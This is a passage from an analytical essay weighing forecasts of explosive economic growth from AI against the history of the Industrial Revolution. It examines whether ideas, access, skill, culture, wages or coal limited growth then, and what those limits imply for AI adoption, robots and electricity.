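In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) develop the case in three ways, starting with the feedback loop. Using one estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling every input that money can buy raised output by more than about 60%, because better technology would supply the rest of the doubling in output.

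They then assume no technological progress and ask how fast an economy could grow just by building digital workers. Growth passes 30% a year if a worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. From a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost at $15,000, which requires an investment share of about 20%, a level many countries have reached. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Chip prices could fall enough to offset that difference in about eight years at the rate the paper cites. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

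Their last argument allows for a temporary surge. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free and people moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise a hundredfold under moderate assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise works out to an average of 30% a year if it takes about 17.5 years, but only 9.6% a year if it takes 50.

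### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to the prediction of explosive growth. They judge four very unlikely to prevent such growth: that research will prove harder than expected, that people will insist on human-made goods and services, that earlier technologies such as electricity did not speed growth up, and that physics sets a limit. They rate the other five unlikely, rather than very unlikely, to prevent it: regulation, slow automation, AI too unreliable to deploy, statistics that fail to record the growth, and shortages of land, energy or capital.

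These forecasts use the Industrial Revolution as evidence about regulation. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers carried both abroad. This shows that one country struggled to keep a valuable technology from others, but it is weaker evidence about rules on domestic use, such as a requirement that a doctor approve each prescription, because hospitals are easier to inspect than borders.

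They find slow automation a more compelling objection than most. If automating physical work takes decades longer than automating office work, the gains could spread out enough to keep growth below 30%. They reply that progress in AI should close the gap within thirty or forty years at most. They add that the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains, because each had been limiting the output of everything already automated. Land and energy are distant limits, since cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land and energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It is harder to say how fast anyone could build the power stations, and the nearest precedent they offer is China's best years, when growth was about 15%.

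If five independent objections to explosive growth each had a 15% chance of being decisive, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the real figure is lower because the objections tend to be correlated. AI that can overcome one bottleneck can probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low.

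The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls such results a "trivial consequence" of knife-edge assumptions. If the returns to adding machines and AI workers fall even slightly short of constant, growth eventually slows. This counts against the digital-worker calculation, which assumes exactly constant returns. But the slowdown may be a long way off. Suppose that doubling all inputs raised output by 93% instead of 100%. By the time inputs had grown a hundredfold, a growth rate of 30% would have fallen only to about 24%. The argument from the research loop has more room, since it only needs a doubling of inputs to raise output by 60%.

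Davidson is more cautious, putting the chance of explosive growth this century at a little over 10%. That estimate multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. The estimate for AI's arrival dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so a reader who has since become more confident about AI can raise it without changing the other. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow as the number of researchers levels off.

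To the objection that growth of 30% a year lies far outside experience, Davidson replies that 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 were also unprecedented. This reply is weaker than it seems because the 1400 figure comes from the premodern data that Garfinkel distrusts, which leaves the modern rise as the only secure example.

### Size and speed in the 2026 statement

By July 2026 the comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution had spread well beyond specialists. More than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in a "vastly shorter" time, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026). The signatories included senior figures at AI companies, such as Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and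 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise the statement and had joined Anthropic's economic research team that March, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but that AI "may give us only a few years".

A transformation could be both larger and shorter than the Industrial Revolution without producing 30% annual growth. Crafts estimates that British output per hour rose about 1.6-fold between 1769 and 1856, and about 3.4-fold between 1769 and 1913. The table shows the annual growth needed to repeat those gains in less time.

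| Gain to repeat | Over 20 years | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769–1856 (1.6-fold) | 2.3% | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| 1769–1913 (3.4-fold) | 6.4% | 13% | 28% |

An economy growing at less than 5% a year could match the whole gain of 1769–1856 in a decade. That growth rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China has sustained considerably faster growth. Even achieving the larger gain in five years would require growth just below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The statement's main demand, for policies and institutions to deal with risks such as large-scale job losses, could therefore be justified at growth rates far below those that Davidson or Erdil and Besiroglu discuss.

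## Deciding whether ideas, access or skill was scarce

To repeat the gains of 1769–1856 in a decade, AI would have to overcome whatever slowed them the first time. Knowledge-driven accounts suggest four possible limits: new ideas, access to existing ideas, the skill to build and maintain machines, and a culture willing to adopt them. The forecast depends on which of these mattered, because AI affects them at different speeds. A language model can explain a published technique to millions of people on the day the model is released, but a robot that carries out the technique needs a factory to build it and a customer willing to use it.

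Ideas, access or skill counts as scarce here if more of it would have raised output with everything else unchanged. Historians cannot test this by experiment, but they can compare places that had plenty of one and little of another, and look at what employers competed for.

### New ideas

The case that new ideas were scarce rests on Mokyr's argument that craftsmen's small improvements eventually run out. Bleaching fits this well. Clothmakers used to whiten linen over weeks or months with sunlight and sour milk, and getting better at this would not have led them to chlorine, a gas first isolated in 1774. The French chemist Claude Louis Berthollet experimented with chlorine and found a much faster way to bleach. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) reports that most of France's leading textile firms applied his results.

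According to Nuvolari, historians have mostly treated such cases as exceptions. A comparison of Britain and France also suggests that ideas were not the main limit. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, point out that the leading theorists of machinery in the late eighteenth century lived in France. Gaspard de Prony's 1790 textbook had a better chapter on steam engines than anything available in English, yet Britain led in building them. A Swiss manufacturer who visited Britain in 1766 said that a perfect thing had to be "invented in France and worked out in England".

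Comparing Britain with France can explain why one pulled ahead, but because ideas cross borders, it cannot rule out a shortage of ideas that held both back.

The AI counterpart is automated research, and its likely effect depends on the kind of invention. Mokyr separates macroinventions, which are radical ideas with no clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small improvements to existing techniques. He thinks economic incentives strongly affect microinventions but only weakly affect macroinventions, which come largely from luck. On that view, automated researchers would most predictably speed up microinventions. They would also produce more macroinventions if luck depends on the number of attempts, but nobody could predict when.

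### Access to existing ideas

According to the access account, much of the necessary knowledge existed, but the people who could have used it had not heard of it or could not afford it. The best statistical evidence comes from sales of the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert. About half of its illustrated plates covered manufacturing. An edition of 1777–1779 cost a fifth as much as the original, but that was still about 26 weeks' wages for a carpenter. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of where the sets went, which records 7,081 subscriptions in France.

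Squicciarini and Voigtländer matched the list to 193 French cities, of which 85 had at least one subscriber. They tested whether cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, allowing for differences such as initial size, seaports, universities and early printing. They used population to measure growth because detailed regional income figures do not exist.

Among cities with any subscribers, one at the 75th percentile of subscriber density grew about 0.3 log points more than a city with none. This made it about 35% larger by 1850 than it would otherwise have been, when a typical city had grown by about 45%. Subscriber density had no significant link with growth between 1700 and 1750, before France began to industrialize. Neither literacy nor a city's total purchases of books from the same publishing house reliably predicted growth.

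A survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839–1847 suggests that the link worked mainly through higher productivity in innovative industries. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used wages as a stand-in for productivity and compared districts with no subscribers to those at the 90th percentile. Wages in older industries, such as leather, were 2–8% higher in the districts with many subscribers. In innovative industries, such as textiles, the gap was 10–14 percentage points larger.

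Wealth could explain some of this, since rich cities could afford both encyclopedias and machines. But the number of noble families, a rough measure of wealth, did not predict growth by itself. Growth before the 1770s could also have created demand for the book, although cities with scientific societies founded before 1750 show a similar pattern. Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscribers as a sign that a city had a scientifically minded elite, and do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* caused the growth.

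Access is hard to separate from the other limits because a subscriber might have been an inventor, an investor or an engineer. Reading was also not enough. In the early nineteenth century, more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France, many of them to supply skills that French firms lacked.

Mokyr returned to the importance of access on 10 November 2026 on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*. A host asked whether predictions about AI should change if it mainly repeats existing human knowledge. Mokyr answered that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and "in order to recombine them, you have to know what's there". Easier access to knowledge makes recombination easier.

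Access to more ideas could matter a great deal because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Someone who knows 1,000 ideas can form about 500,000 pairs, while a system with access to 100,000 can form about five billion, or 10,000 times as many. Most pairs are useless, however. If one in a million is useful, the five billion contain 5,000 useful ones, and finding each by trial and error would take about a million tests. Access therefore speeds up invention most where AI can identify promising combinations or where tests are cheap, as they are in software.

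Language models also save researchers time on searching, which is a smaller and more certain gain. If a researcher spends a fifth of the week looking for information, eliminating all of that time would raise output by at most 25%.

### Skill to build and maintain machines

James Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765 and built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768. The idea was correct, but the cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. A steam engine needs a piston that slides freely and lets almost no steam past. Newcomen's engines sealed the gap with a layer of water on top of the piston. Watt could not do the same, because the water would have cooled the cylinder, which his design had to keep hot. He needed a large cylinder that was round and straight along its whole length, but could not get one. When his backer John Roebuck asked what was holding up the engines, Watt replied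 that it was "always smith-work".

In 1774 Watt moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham. The ironmaster John Wilkinson had recently found a better way to bore cannon, and in 1775 he built a machine that bored cylinders accurately. Earlier boring bars had support at only one end, so the cutter sagged and followed any bend in the casting. Wilkinson ran the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Boulton reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. The first commercial engines went to work in 1776.

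Poor workmanship explains only part of the eleven years between the idea and the product, because Watt spent much of that time earning a living as a surveyor and Roebuck went bankrupt. Workmanship also remained a problem after good cylinders became available. Poor castings were the most common reason that early Watt engines performed badly. Boilers leaked until the middle of the nineteenth century, and operators often plugged the leaks with oatmeal or dung.

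Crucible steel, which the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman invented in 1740, is further evidence that skill was scarce. Huntsman's competitors in Sheffield soon copied the process. French manufacturers had strong government support but could not make consistently good steel. Differences in fuel and materials may have contributed, but so did the lack of workers who knew how to handle them.

Kelly and colleagues tested the role of skill across the 41 counties of England. They needed to know where mechanics were before the factories spread, and no survey from the time recorded this. Instead they used the 1851 census to find men in their sixties who were mechanics or toolmakers, and sorted them by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships around the late 1790s. The team then compared each county's share of such men with the share of its male workers in textiles in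 1831. The main result is roughly

log(textile share) = 2.0 × log(skill) − 6.1 × log(wage) + 0.8 × log(market access) + other terms,

where the wage is a farm labourer's pay in the 1760s. A county with 10% more mechanics than an otherwise similar one had a textile share about 21% higher. A county with 10% higher wages had a share about 44% lower. The equation accounts for 70% of the variation between counties. Literacy, local banks and booksellers added almost nothing to it.

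Cotton mills might have created mechanics instead of the other way round. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees families paid for watchmaking apprenticeships between 1750 and 1780. Fees tended to be lower where many masters competed for apprentices, and later mills could not have affected them. When they used only the differences in skill that these fees predict, the estimate rose from 2 to about 3.2, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 5.4. The result supports skill as a cause, but the wide range leaves the size of its effect uncertain.

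The measure of skill is the study's main weakness. The men it counts learned their trades a generation after Arkwright's patent, when the mills were already changing what local boys trained for. Counts of watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths explained little, although watchmakers feature prominently in written histories of textile machinery. Mechanical skill also did not predict employment in metallurgy. Kelly and colleagues explain that metalworking still depended on older forging and smelting skills, which their measure does not capture. This is plausible, but it means the statistical case for mechanical skill covers only textiles.

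The English study comes closest to testing access against skill, because it measures both. Skill clearly predicted growth better than the number of booksellers did, but that number is a poor measure of access to technical knowledge. In France, total book sales did not predict growth either, while sales of one technical reference work did. The evidence therefore best supports skill as a limit on English textiles between the 1770s and the 1830s, though access may also have been a limit. The English study, which Mokyr co-wrote, does not treat skill as sufficient, because craftsmen also depended on discoveries such as Torricelli's.

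### Whether AI can learn a craft

Mokyr's point about recombination applies to recorded knowledge but not to tacit skill. British furnace workers had to keep a large furnace at an even, high heat for days, using coal whose chemistry varied greatly from place to place. They learned to do this over generations, and the historian J. R. Harris called such skills "unanalysable pieces of expertise". Training a language model on everything those workers wrote would give it very little knowledge of how to run a furnace.

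One reply is that AI can learn from video, sensors and simulation as well as text. Video records how a skilled person moves, but not how hard they press. Sensors can measure force, temperature and vibration, including things a worker reacts to but can't describe. Simulation lets a robot practise millions of times without breaking anything, but the usefulness of that practice depends on how accurately friction and wear are simulated.

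In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, without any practice on a real one. Ordinary software worked out the turns, so the difficulty was in carrying them out, much as it had been for Watt. The hand solved about 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

By April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence had robots that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered. The company trained the robots' control model, π0.5, on about 400 hours of similar robots doing housework in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. The robots performed worse when the company left out data from other types of robot, so some of what one type of robot learned was useful to another. Robotics has had more than a year and a half to improve since then, so this result is a minimum for what robots can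 do at the end of 2026.

Housework requires less precision than toolmaking, but precision is no longer the main obstacle to automation. Modern machine tools bore metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. It is harder to automate installing an unfamiliar machine, finding out why it vibrates or building a new experimental apparatus, because each job is a little different. The 2025 result is encouraging because the robots coped with unfamiliar rooms, though tidying a bedroom is much simpler than repairing a turbine.

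Skill can also spread faster with AI than it did in Watt's workshop, where every new mechanic needed years of apprenticeship. Once one robot has learned a task, its maker can copy the software to thousands of identical robots within hours.

The robots themselves take longer to build. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. If supplying mechanical skill across the world economy took 100 million robots, reaching that number would take about 36 years at 9% annual growth and less than eight at 50%. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on how fast factories can expand as on how fast robots learn.

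### A culture willing to adopt

Mokyr also holds that sustained growth requires a society open to change, because new technology creates losers as well as winners. As *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (Conversable Economist, 2025) summarises his argument, established groups often resist new technology to protect their privileges. Britain's response to machine-breaking riots is good evidence for this. The government sided firmly with the innovators and suppressed the riots, while elites elsewhere in Europe were more willing to compromise. According to Nuvolari, Mokyr thinks the British government's stance may have helped start and sustain the Industrial Revolution there.

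National policy cannot explain the differences within England, however. In the mid-eighteenth century, Gloucestershire dominated the English woollen industry, but it failed to mechanize, and West Yorkshire overtook it under the same laws and government. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to Gloucestershire's lack of mechanics. Local attitudes may have mattered too, since cloth workers in neighbouring Wiltshire attacked mills in 1802. Openness to change is harder to measure than the number of mechanics, so the role of culture is harder to test.

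For AI, this limit consists largely of decisions by firms, regulators and courts. A company can give its staff a language model in a day, which is far easier than building a cotton mill. But letting the model approve loans or prescribe drugs requires the company to change who does the work and who is liable for mistakes. AI can help with paperwork and retraining, but it cannot make a regulator or a board accept the risk.

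Customers also have to want the results. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle observes that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how it could raise productivity, and few ask what the extra productivity will be for. Her example is a set of Anthropic scenarios that start from AI's effects on jobs and have annual growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%. Cheaper work would not produce 15.4% growth unless people also found enough new things worth buying.

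### What each limit implies for AI

Competition for workers can help identify which limit matters most at a given time. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken so many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers that ordinary business suffered. A similar shortage of skill today would raise technicians' pay and the price of laboratory time relative to the cost of office work. If adoption were the limit, finished designs would wait for permits or management approval. Laboratories with idle equipment and nothing promising to test would point to a shortage of ideas.

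The speeds below are rough judgments, and each applies only if the other three limits do not bind. If several bind at once, work that depends on all of them can proceed only as fast as the slowest one allows.

| Limit | Historical evidence | What AI would have to change | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas | Chlorine bleaching came from chemistry, but France led in theory and Britain in industry | Automate research, including the choice of problems and the checking of results | A few years in mathematics and software; elsewhere, as fast as experiments allow |
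| Access to existing ideas | French cities with more *Encyclopédie* subscribers grew faster after 1750 | Make knowledge easy to find, understand and trust | Months to a few years, with a one-off gain from faster searching and a less certain one from new combinations |
| Skill to build and maintain machines | Watt's engine needed Wilkinson's boring machine; counties with more mechanics had more textile work | Teach robots varied physical tasks and build enough robots and laboratory equipment | About 8 to 36 years to reach 100 million robots, at 50% and 9% annual growth |
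| Culture willing to adopt | Britain put down machine-breaking, but Gloucestershire still failed to mechanize | Give firms, regulators and customers good reasons to use it | Months for office software; years or decades where law or liability has to change |

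## Weighing coal, wages and land against knowledge

These four limits all concern what people knew, could do or would accept. Some economic historians instead attribute industrialization mainly to the price of labour, the supply of energy or the scarcity of land. If one of them is right, the amount of knowledge AI can produce is the wrong starting point for a growth forecast.

Suppose AI doubled the number of useful inventions each year. If knowledge was the limit on growth, growth should rise soon afterwards. If machines spread because wages were high, many of the new inventions would go unused wherever workers cost less than machines. If energy was the limit, most of the inventions would go unused until more power stations were built. If growth took off because the economy came to need less land, the closest modern equivalent would be an economy that needs less labour, and extra inventions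 would matter mainly as a way of replacing workers.

### High wages and the spinning jenny

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialized first because its labour was expensive while its capital and coal were cheap. Machines that replaced workers with capital and energy were therefore profitable in Britain but lost money elsewhere, so people elsewhere had no good reason to develop them.

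Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tests this on the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. The jenny used one wheel to turn a row of spindles, and a sliding bar of clamps replaced her hand. A spinning wheel cost about one shilling and a 24-spindle jenny about 70 shillings. One woman worked either machine, so the jenny raised capital per worker about seventyfold.

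Allen finds the rate of return, r, that makes the jenny's price equal to the savings it brings:

J = sum over t = 1 to n of (w × ΔL − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t.

J is the price, w is a full day's wage, ΔL is the number of days of labour saved each year, m is yearly maintenance and n is the machine's life in years. The labour saved is

ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P),

where Y is days worked per year, D is the fraction of each day spent spinning, and P is output per hour compared with the wheel. In Allen's central case a woman spins for 40% of the day on 250 days a year, and the jenny triples her output per hour. It therefore saves 250 × 0.4 × 2/3, or about 67 full days a year.

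| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Annual return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments yielded about 15%, so the jenny was well worth buying in England but not in France. When Allen varies D and P, the English return ranges from 12% to 59%, while the French return barely reaches 15% in the best case. The central estimate for India is −5.2%, but Allen had no Indian jenny prices and inferred one from other goods. Some of the European inputs are also rough. For example, the maintenance rate comes from a hand-operated spinning machine of the 1950s.

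Adoption followed the same pattern. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. French producers had access to the design, because a government inspector, John Holker, had sent his son to Lancashire for a jenny in 1771 and officials promoted copies of it.

Hargreaves is also a poor fit for Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment. He was an illiterate weaver, his first backer was a small farmer who traded in cloth, and his machine owed nothing to science. Allen accepts that one exception does not refute Mokyr's account.

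### Challenges to Allen's numbers

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to Allen's assumption that a spinner who buys a jenny makes no more yarn than before. She finishes in a third of the time and uses the machine only 33 days a year. If she worked the same hours as before and sold the extra yarn, the return would be 139% in England and 53.5% in France. Both are far above 15%, so the difference in wages would not explain why the French held back from buying jennies.

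Allen agrees in *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018) that this is more realistic, but replies that a spinner also had to clean and card the cotton (comb it into loose strands), which the jenny did not speed up. By his estimates, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of labour, of which spinning took only one. Tripling the speed of spinning would cut the total to 1.40 days and raise output by about 48% rather than 200%. Putting that smaller gain into Gragnolati and colleagues' version gives a return of about 22% in England, while in France the jenny would earn back only about half its price in ten years. Allen's conclusion still holds, but only if the spinner carded her own cotton. If she received cotton already carded, the jenny would have been profitable in France too.

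The wage figures are also in dispute. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected pay records from merchants, farms, workhouses and spinning schools. Most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day and spun well under half a pound of yarn, whereas Allen assumed 8 pence and a full pound for a full day's work in the mid-eighteenth century. Allen answers that most were working part-time. At 40% of a full day, they would have earned 3.2 pence, which matches the records. He adds that pupils and people on poor relief were slower than ordinary spinners.

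The two sides draw different conclusions about how much a spinner produced, even from the same source, Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade. Guest gives a spinning cost of 9 pence a pound, which Allen divides by a servant's daily wage to infer that a woman could spin about 0.9 pounds a day. In *Losing the Thread*, their reply to Allen, Humphries and Schneider instead use Guest's remark that a weaver needed three helpers to supply 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days. If half of the helpers' labour went into spinning, each spinner made only 0.57 pounds a day.

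Humphries and Schneider's stronger reply is that merchants paid by the pound, so a merchant looking for savings would care about the price of a pound of yarn, however long it took to spin. They find no rise around 1760 in 2,187 records of these prices. Allen had earlier estimated that spinners' pay peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, which fit the timing of the new machines well, but he left that figure out of his reply.

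This evidence weakens Allen's account of when the jenny appeared more than his account of where. Flat spinning costs cannot explain why it appeared in the 1760s rather than the 1720s. Humphries and Schneider did not collect French wages, so spinning could still have cost more in England than in France. But the wage level also matters, because if 3.5 pence was pay for a full day, Allen's original calculation gives a return on the jenny in England of about 12%, below what other investments earned.

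Kelly and colleagues' comparison of English counties raises a further difficulty for the high-wage explanation, because textile work grew most where farm wages had been low. But it does not settle whether England's high wages relative to other countries encouraged mechanization. A mill owner could seek out the cheapest workers in England and still find them expensive compared with machines.

### Coal and the energy limits of land

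Cheap energy is one part of Allen's account, but it is central to that of the Cambridge historian Tony Wrigley. Wrigley called the world before coal "the organic economy", as Campop (2024), the Cambridge population-history group, explains. Nearly all energy came from land, because plants fed people and animals, and wood supplied heat. Wind and water added a little. In VoxEU's *Industrial revolution energy revolution*, Wrigley notes that plants capture less than 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches them. Producing more charcoal meant giving up land that could have grown food.

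Coal removed this constraint because it is a stock of energy from plants that grew millions of years ago. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley argues that no country could have made iron on a large scale or run railways on the energy its plants captured each year. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites two of his calculations. Making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. By 1800, English coal supplied as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of England's area.

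Without coal, land would have tightly limited iron production. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution* cites an estimate that woodland covering half of Britain could have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. Britain made 2.5 million tonnes in 1850, and making that much with charcoal would have required woodland covering the whole island.

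Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's importance with the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 and a map of 124 coalfields. If coal-using technology drove growth, being near a coalfield should have made little difference before the technology spread and a large difference afterwards. Their basic equation is

log(population) = city effect + period effect + β × log(nearness to coal) × after + other terms,

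where "after" is 1 for dates later than 1750 and 0 for earlier ones. The city effect removes permanent advantages, such as being a capital, and the period effect removes growth that all cities shared. The other terms allow for national differences, access to the sea and the suitability of the soil for potatoes, among other things. Miners might also have opened coalfields because a growing city was nearby. To deal with this, Fernihough and O'Rourke used distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and which no city could have put there.

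Being near coal had no clear effect on the size of European cities before 1750 but a strong effect later, with the change coming earlier in Britain than on the Continent. Fernihough and O'Rourke's 2014 paper attributes about 60% of the growth in Europe's city population between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology. The published version (2021) confirms the timing.

The timing is more reliable than the 60% share. The 2014 paper measures nearness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, so removing coal's whole effect amounts to moving every city 10,000 kilometres from the nearest coalfield. A comparison with cities 1,000 kilometres away would give a smaller share. The method compares cities with one another, so it cannot fully separate new growth from people moving to the coalfields. It also measures population, which can rise without people becoming richer.

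### When coal and knowledge needed each other

England used coal long before growth took off. According to *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, well over a century before Watt's engine. This supports Mokyr's side of the debate, as summarised by Fernihough and O'Rourke, which holds that coal had always been in the ground and it took new technology to realise its potential. Mokyr argues that without coal, inventors would have looked for substitutes. In this view, scarcity is "a steering mechanism" that affects the direction of invention but does not start it.

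Coal had substitutes. Steam supplied only 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 installed horsepower in 1800, and still slightly less than half in 1830. Coal cost at least twice as much in Ireland as in Britain, but fuel made up no more than 4% of costs outside metalworking, and Ireland's lower wages should have more than offset the extra expense. The economic historians Gregory Clark and David Jacks calculated that replacing Britain's coal with Baltic timber would have cost at most 4% of national income even in the 1860s, though they accept that timber would have been running short by then.

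However, an industry could depend on coal even if coal made up a small share of its costs. Between 1875 and 1884, British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, but their fuel bills were low because coal was abundant.

Coal and knowledge are rival explanations for some industries. Chlorine bleaching came from chemistry and needed little coal, while household heating used a lot of coal and little new knowledge. The spinning jenny depended on neither coal nor science, so the competing explanations for it are wages and mechanical skill.

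Draining mines took both knowledge and cheap coal. Flooding limited mines to a depth of about 50 metres until Newcomen's engine could pump out the water and let miners reach deeper coal. The engine wasted so much fuel that it made most sense at a coal mine, where fuel was cheapest. Cheap coal made this crude engine worth running long enough for Smeaton and Watt to improve it. Ironmaking also needed both, since coal could not replace charcoal on a large scale until ironmasters learned to smelt with coke, a purified form of coal. Abraham Darby managed this in 1709, but the method spread widely only after 1750.

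When two causes have little effect without each other, dividing the credit between them makes little sense. Suppose an economy produces 100 with neither coal nor engines, 105 with either one alone, and 160 with both. Removing either from the economy that has both reduces output by 55. The two losses add up to 110, but the gain from having both was 60. Fernihough and O'Rourke's 60% is a joint effect of this kind, because they estimate what coal-using technology contributed, so the remaining 40% is not the contribution of knowledge.

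### Replacing land then and labour now

A 2026 argument about AI starts from Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that production came to depend much less on land. Between 1600 and 1800, towns and workshops grew, but they still relied on land for food, fuel and materials. Steam then removed much of that limit, and growth jumped. Today, labour is the input that investment cannot quickly increase. If AI let firms replace labour with computing, as steam had let them replace land with coal, growth could jump again. The period 1970–2022, when software spread but most work still needed people, would correspond to 1600–1800.

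A simple model shows how this could raise growth without any increase in the rate of invention. Suppose the number of workers is fixed, capital grows as fast as output, and labour earns a share s of income. Then

output growth = productivity growth + (1 − s) × output growth,

which simplifies to

output growth = productivity growth ÷ s.

If productivity grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.7% a year when labour's share is 60% and by 10% a year when labour's share is 10%.

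The argument includes two tests of whether this is happening. The first is whether the AI sector comes to produce a large majority of the economy's output. This sector consists of all services that AI systems perform directly, including through robots. The second is whether labour receives only a small share of income across the sector's whole supply chain, from software developers and chip factories to construction firms and power companies. In the table, labour's share in the rest of the economy stays at 60% and productivity grows by 1% a year.

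| AI sector's share of output | Labour share in its supply chain | Labour share in whole economy | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 58% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 8% | 13% |

In this model, an AI sector that makes up 80% of the economy adds nothing to growth if its suppliers are as labour-intensive as other producers. Even in the most extreme case in the table, growth is well below 30% a year, so explosive growth would also require faster productivity growth or an even lower labour share.

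Labour's share of the whole economy has not fallen much in the 2020s, and good estimates of its share in the AI supply chain do not yet exist. An AI company's own payroll is a poor measure of that share because it leaves out wages paid by suppliers. Suppose a company earns $100, pays $20 in wages, keeps $10 as profit and spends $70 on chips, buildings and electricity. If 40% of that $70 ends up as wages at its suppliers, labour's share is 48%.

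The second test can also mislead. If a chip designer with few competitors raises its prices, labour's share falls even though production needs as many people as before. Hours of work per unit of AI service would better measure dependence on labour.

Another weakness of the comparison with land is that labour has far more uses than farmland did, and coal replaced land in only some of its uses. People might also spend much of their extra income on services that still need workers, such as health care, and this spending would limit the AI sector's share.

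### Computing, electricity and chips

Applied to AI, Allen's comparison is between the price of computing and wages. Suppose a subscription to an AI system costs $2,400 a year everywhere and saves a tenth of a worker's time. That time is worth $6,000 where the worker costs $60,000 a year, but only $600 where the worker costs $6,000. Firms in rich countries would adopt the system first, and poorer countries would follow as the price fell. Cotton machinery spread in this way. By 1850 the spinning mule, a descendant of the jenny, was profitable in many countries where the jenny had not been.

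High wages also encourage developers to automate the most expensive work. But automation can weaken this incentive by lowering wages. Hand spinners' earnings fell in the 1780s as machines competed with them, and if AI pushes wages down, automating the remaining tasks will save less.

The supply of computing is growing much faster than the supply of most machines ever has. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That should make computing cheaper relative to labour, unless demand grows faster.

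Electricity use is growing more slowly. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that in November 2026 the agency projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for roughly three quarters of the increase. The obstacles the IEA identified include slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the final assembly of chips into usable units).

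These two trends are hard to reconcile without much more efficient chips. Suppose AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. On the IEA's projection, they would use nearly 490 in 2030, about five times as much. If installed computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 98 times as large in 2030 as in 2025. Each unit of electricity would then have to support about twenty times as much computing, which means efficiency would have to rise by more than 80% a year. Otherwise, computing power must grow more slowly or electricity supply must grow faster than the IEA expects.

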